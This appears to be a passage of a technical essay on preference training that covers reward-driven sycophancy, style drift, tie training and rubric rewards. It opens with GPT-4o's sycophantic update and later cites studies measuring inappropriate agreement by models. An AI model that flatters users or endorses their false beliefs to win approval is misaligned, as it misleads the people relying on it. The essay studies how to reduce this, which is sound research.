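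OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because of the positive user results. Those results relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, so a model that had learned to please users would likely do well on them.

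The episode is much better evidence of a changed reward than of saturation. OpenAI's new reward could have made the model more sycophantic even if its answers still varied widely in quality. The behaviour also appeared with a single update, while saturation would normally build up over many rounds.

Saturation may still have made GPT-4o easier to push toward sycophancy. If its answers had varied little in quality, even a small reward for pleasing users could have determined which ones training reinforced. OpenAI published nothing about how much their quality varied. The rollback doesn't help separate the causes either, because it reversed all the changes at once. Training the same checkpoint with and without the thumbs reward would show how much that reward contributed to sycophancy, and comparing its effect on prompts with wide and narrow gaps in answer quality would show whether saturation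 made the problem worse.

Thumbs ratings also differ from ordinary comparisons because users rate answers to their own prompts, so a user with a false belief judges the answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, because prompt writers often share the mistake in the prompt. Nobody has tested this directly. Arena's voters also write their own prompts, and they showed the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims, but the data sets differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A direct test would have each prompt's writer and an independent rater judge the same pairs of answers.

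Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a small test of how the definition of a reward affects sycophancy. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised these values. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

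Sycophancy also varies with the subject and context of use. Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Raters can seldom check answers on these two subjects, so secondary preferences could often decide comparisons. But users may also push back harder on them, which alone could make a model give in more often.

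Some of the sycophancy users see comes from the context rather than a change in training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models, with no change to the models' weights.

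## What to do with near-tied pairs

Harder prompts and older rejected answers can make near-ties rarer, and a length penalty can offset raters' bias toward longer answers. A developer will still collect many pairs that raters can barely tell apart, and has to decide whether to train on them and how to label them.

Suppose two answers are equal in quality, but only one has headings, and raters choose it 60% of the time. Let m be the model's current score for the answer with headings minus its score for the other. If a share p of the labels favours headings, each training step under the Bradley-Terry loss changes m, on average, in proportion to p − σ(m). The table shows this change for five ways of treating the pair.

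| Treatment | Push when the model is indifferent (m = 0) | Push when it already favours headings (m = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the raters' choices | +0.10 | 0 |
| Keep them at a fifth of the usual weight | +0.02 | 0 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Record a tie | 0 | −0.19 |
| Assign the label at random | 0 | −0.10 |

The developer needs a loss with a third outcome to record a tie. One extension of the Bradley-Terry model, of the kind Guo and colleagues use to train with ties, gives the answer with headings a probability σ(m − κ) of winning and the other answer σ(−m − κ). The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The table uses κ = 0.5.

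If the developer drops near-tied pairs, the model keeps any preference for headings it learned from other pairs. Labeling the near-tied pairs as ties or at random pulls that preference back toward zero.

### Dropping and down-weighting

Whether dropping near-ties reduces drift depends on how raters use style. Under a threshold rule like Tversky's, style decides only the near-ties, so dropping those pairs removes its influence. If raters instead add style to quality, headings shift the log-odds by 0.4 in every pair, and a reward model fitted to the remaining pairs still learns that 0.4. Weighting pairs by their quality gap has the same limitation.

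Developers also rarely know the quality gap between two answers. They usually filter pairs by how strongly raters preferred the winner, or by the difference between the answers' overall scores, and both measures are affected by style. A pair could pass such a filter because one answer is much better formatted, even if its content is no better.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how the score margin between the two answers in a pair affects DPO. They had a language model score answers from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs with different margins. Averaged over the benchmarks, moderate margins (2 or 3) beat close ones (1) by 1.3 points and wide ones (4 or more) by 5.4 points. Close pairs were therefore more useful than pairs with an obvious winner. On Arena-Hard, moderate margins beat close ones by only 0.2 points.

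Among pairs with similar margins, those whose winner scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than those whose winner scored 6 or less. This is encouraging for late-stage training because it suggests that two good answers can still teach a model a lot if the judge can tell them apart.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that DPO worked worse as margins narrowed, but it argues for keeping the hardest pairs and training on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, starts with DPO on the pairs with larger margins, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a margin below 0.5. These pairs make up 12% of the data, about the share that Guo and colleagues found to have tied scores, so most are probably exact ties. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3 8B.

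| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| SelectiveDPO, which drops difficult pairs | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

The gain depends on the threshold and the benchmark. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half of the pairs counted as difficult, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO won fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO (16.6% versus 20.4%).

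Fine-tuning on the chosen answer avoids making an equally good rejected answer less likely. But it also teaches the model the chosen answer's style, and when the scores are tied, the choice of which answer to imitate is arbitrary.

Neither paper measures style drift directly. AIR's main results are benchmark scores. Pang and colleagues take the higher length-controlled win rate as a sign that MixDPO counteracts overly long answers. But the raw win rate exceeds the length-controlled one by 22 points for MixDPO and by 7 for ordinary DPO. A wider gap usually means longer answers, so MixDPO may have increased length as well as quality.

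### How a style feature gains weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose tie training, which is training on ties with random labels. They first explain how DPO comes to rely on spurious features, which correlate with quality or with winning in the training data but don't affect an answer's true value.

They treat DPO as a logistic regression on the differences between winning and losing answers, and assume that differences in score stay small. With one quality feature and one style feature, their solution reduces to

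style weight = (2/β) · (Vq·μs − K·μq) / (Vq·Vs − K²)

Here μq and μs are the average differences in quality and style, winner minus loser. Vq and Vs are the averages of the squared differences, and K is the average product of the two differences.

Style can gain weight in two ways. If winners have more headings than losers on average, μs is positive and the first term raises the weight on headings. If headings and quality are correlated, K is not zero, and some of the weight that should go to quality goes to style instead. The second can happen even if winners and losers have the same number of headings on average.

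Moya and colleagues prove that either route generically gives style a nonzero weight, but there are exceptions. An important one is a rater who judges only quality and follows the Bradley-Terry model. If a is that rater's weight on quality, then for small differences μq = a·Vq/2 and μs = a·K/2, and the two terms cancel exactly. This agrees with the earlier result that a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the raters' own weights when the formula describes them correctly.

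The terms don't cancel if raters themselves reward style, or if the model measures quality imperfectly. In the second case, suppose its measurement contains an independent error with variance e. Then Vq becomes Vq + e, and the numerator becomes a·K·e/2. Style gains weight because it helps predict quality that the model can't measure directly. That may be why the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests learned to favour jargon more than people did.

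Experiments by He and colleagues show how harmful a systematic difference between chosen and rejected answers can be. With a balanced mix of the trained model's answers and other models' answers, the average score over three benchmarks was 29.4. It fell to 23.4 when every chosen answer came from the trained model and every rejected one from other models, and to 15.9 when they reversed the sources. They suspect that the model learned superficial differences between the sources. In the reversed case, DPO also lowered the probability of the model's own answers, which could explain part of the larger drop.

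Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The averages in the formula are properties of the data's source, and more pairs only let us estimate them more precisely. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on data with a spurious correlation and tested it on data with the correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

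### Random labels on ties

Tie training adds pairs of answers with equal quality but different styles to the ordinary data, with the winner of each pair chosen by coin flip. The loss function stays the same.

Random labels reduce the style weight because the Bradley-Terry loss produces larger updates for labels the model gave a low probability. Suppose the model scores a response with headings 2 points higher than one without. A label favouring headings raises that lead with a relative strength of 0.12, while a label against them lowers it with a relative strength of 0.88. With random labels, the lead shrinks on average until it reaches zero, where the two updates are equal in size. Because the responses don't differ in quality, the pair doesn't directly change the quality weight.

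In the formula, ties increase the average squared style difference without adding to μs or K. If style and quality are uncorrelated, tie training multiplies the style weight by

α·Vs / (α·Vs + (1 − α)·T)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs and T is the average squared style difference among the ties. With one tie for every three ordinary pairs, the weight falls by a quarter if T equals Vs, and by 62.5% if T is five times as large.

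Random labels push a model's preference for a feature toward zero and no further, so tie training is less likely to overshoot than Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual data, which overcorrected for structure. Tie training also works on features nobody has listed, as long as some of the tied pairs differ in them.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, which had to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on attributes such as price, distance and rating. Other attributes, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, didn't affect its value but had a 0.99 correlation with it in the training data. The "informative" ties paired hotels of nearly equal value that differed strongly in these irrelevant attributes.

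| Test data | Accuracy after ordinary DPO | Accuracy with informative ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlation removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The paper describes this mix as 30% ties but gives α as 0.3, which under its own definition would mean 70% ties, so the exact proportion is unclear. The extra training data alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same number of ties with less contrast in the irrelevant attributes raised accuracy on the reversed test only to 77%.

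A formula produced the hotel labels, so the experiment tests a misleading correlation rather than a rater's taste for style. The same method should also weaken a taste for style, because it replaces the raters' choices on tied pairs with coin flips. The ordinary pairs would still reflect that taste and increase the weight on style again, so the result would depend on the proportion of tied to ordinary pairs.

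Moya, Matlia and colleagues show in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) that some ties help more than others. Averaged over both possible labels, the strength of the training update from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. A tie that the model already scores equally therefore has no effect. Some ties can increase reliance on style, because the model adjusts its other weights in response. Calculating the exact effect of each tie takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried ranking ties by the size of m, which requires only the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to each answer. Under simplifying assumptions, this is the best ranking that uses m alone.

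The researchers tested the ranking on hotels and on a task closer to real preference data. In the second task, the safer of two answers always won, and they inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more in training and fewer in the test. To create a tie, they removed every emoji from a safe answer and paired it with the original. With 500 ties picked by their m ranking, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 ties picked at random.

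### Finding pairs that are really equal

Both tie-training papers leave open how to find or build reliable ties at scale. Some raters already supply them. For example, tie training could use the near-tied HelpSteer2 pairs that NVIDIA left out of training. Developers can also change an answer's style while trying to preserve its content, then have raters check whether the quality is the same.

A developer might instead ask raters to examine each near-tie more closely and record which answer is slightly better. The tie training paper warns that this can backfire. Spurious features are especially likely to sway such a fine judgment, so the winning answers may have more of them, and training on these labels would then give those features more weight. Data collected to improve quality could therefore produce the effect that the saturation hypothesis describes.

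The main objection to tie training is that pairs raters call equal may differ in quality. In rater-limited saturation, one answer may contain a wrong date that nobody checked. Coin-flip labels on many such pairs would teach the model that dates don't matter. If quality and style are uncorrelated, labelling the ties at random multiplies the quality weight by α·Vq / (α·Vq + (1 − α)·H), where H is the average squared quality difference in the supposed ties. If the answers in those ties differ in quality and style as much as answers in ordinary pairs do, both weights fall by the same proportion and the developer gains nothing. Moya and colleagues tested imperfect ties in a linear model and the method still worked, but style varied fifty times as much as quality in those ties.

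Ranking ties by m could make this problem worse. If raters judge two answers equal but miss an error in one, a model that detects the error may strongly favour the other, and the ranking would put that pair near the top. This is very unlikely to have happened in the published tests, because the researchers built the ties themselves.

Checking near-tied pairs more carefully than the rest of the data is a partial solution. Suppose experts with access to sources find two answers equally accurate, but one looks more convincing at a glance. Labeling that pair at random reduces the weight training gives to looking convincing, but it can't correct for anything that also fools the experts.

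### Cancelling a shared style difference

Sometimes the chosen and rejected answers differ in style in the same way throughout a data set. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied an extreme case. They taught models new facts through further pretraining and then used DPO to help the models recall them. The chosen answer was always a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own, even though the model's answer was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs on one benchmark and 85% on another. Ordinary DPO still made these correct answers less likely, mostly because of their length and wording.

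Dropping the pairs that differ only in style still leaves a push toward the reference style, because the chosen answer has that style in the remaining pairs too. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore use a language model to identify the style-only pairs and swap their labels. Each swapped pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of all pairs that have a factual difference. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3, so the net push toward the reference style is 2 − 3 · (2/3) = 0.

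In the first benchmark, QuALITY, the model has to answer questions about long stories from memory. In the second, AToKE, it has to give facts that have changed over time. The table shows the best accuracy of each method.

| Training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining only | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| DPO corrected for length only | 57.3% | not listed |
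| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The new method averaged 58.6% on QuALITY over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Filtering out style-only pairs never improved on the starting model by more than 0.6 points at any combination of filter strength and learning rate. The AToKE results come from a single run, but two other base models showed the same pattern.

These results show that differences in style can make preference training destroy correct knowledge, and that dropping near-ties may not prevent it. They don't show that style stays the same during training, and the swapped labels cancel the average push on style only at the start. On QuALITY, the best model wrote answers of about 200 words that gave its reasons, while the length-corrected model gave only the letter of its answer. With too much training, 14% of the new method's answers repeated text until they reached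 the length limit.

The weights also rest on the assumption that the style difference is roughly the same in every pair. That is plausible when all the chosen answers come from one source and all the rejected ones from another. In on-policy pairs, either answer may have the headings, so random labels fit better.

### Scoring correctness separately

Developers can avoid some of these problems by scoring responses on specific criteria instead of relying on one overall comparison. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives two correct solutions the same reward, even if they look different. Rubrics can work similarly for tasks that no program can check. For example, a judge can check whether an answer to a medical question names the right drug, gives the right dose and mentions the main risk. The judge gives no credit for headings unless the rubric lists them.

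*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward has to be most accurate among the best answers, and the closed-form optimum shows why. Suppose the reference model gives a poor, a good and an excellent answer equally often, their true rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and β is 0.5. The optimal model gives the excellent answer 88% of the time. That share falls only to 87% if the reward model overrates the poor answer by one point, but to 50% if it overrates the good answer by the same amount.

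Late-stage training depends on this distinction between good and excellent answers. The paper's remedy is to have a language model write a rubric for each prompt, based on example answers from other models. These rubrics should generalise well to new answers because they are designed to ignore irrelevant features.

Even with a rubric, both answers may meet every criterion. They then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This has the same effect as dropping the pair, so training stalls instead of drifting. But even a small added reward for style could restart the drift, especially with GRPO. Style may also affect whether the judge marks a criterion as met.

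More detailed instructions don't always improve the labels. When He et al. added task-specific guidelines to a prompt for comparing two answers, the trained model's average benchmark score fell from 41.2 to 40.3. Asking the judge to score each answer alone, with a short prompt, gave 43.5.

### Which secondary preferences to keep

All of these methods require deciding what counts as quality. Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that style is valuable and hard to separate from information, since retelling familiar material well can produce a best-selling book. If a clear explanation and a muddled one contain the same facts, a reader may learn much more from the clear one. A developer who treated them as tied and picked one at random would be training the model not to favor clarity.

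Tie training can remove unwanted preferences that nobody has listed, but it can remove valuable ones in the same way, and this risk is easy to overlook. Raters who look for ties should therefore compare how useful the answers are to the reader as well as how accurate they are. The developer can also limit the ties to pairs that differ in features it wants to neutralise, such as emojis or stock phrases.

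A secondary preference seems worth keeping if it helps the reader and people would still endorse it after seeing its effect across many answers. Headings in long instructions pass this test, but a preference for the phrase "rather than" fails because readers tire of it. Extra length passes only up to a point. Warmth toward a nervous user is worth keeping, but the developer should check that it doesn't also make the model endorse the user's mistakes.

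Models shouldn't be trained to apply some preferences to every user. A model trained on the average choice in Community Alignment would give everyone bullet points, including the minority of raters who preferred prose. A formatting setting or a record of each user's past choices could serve both groups.
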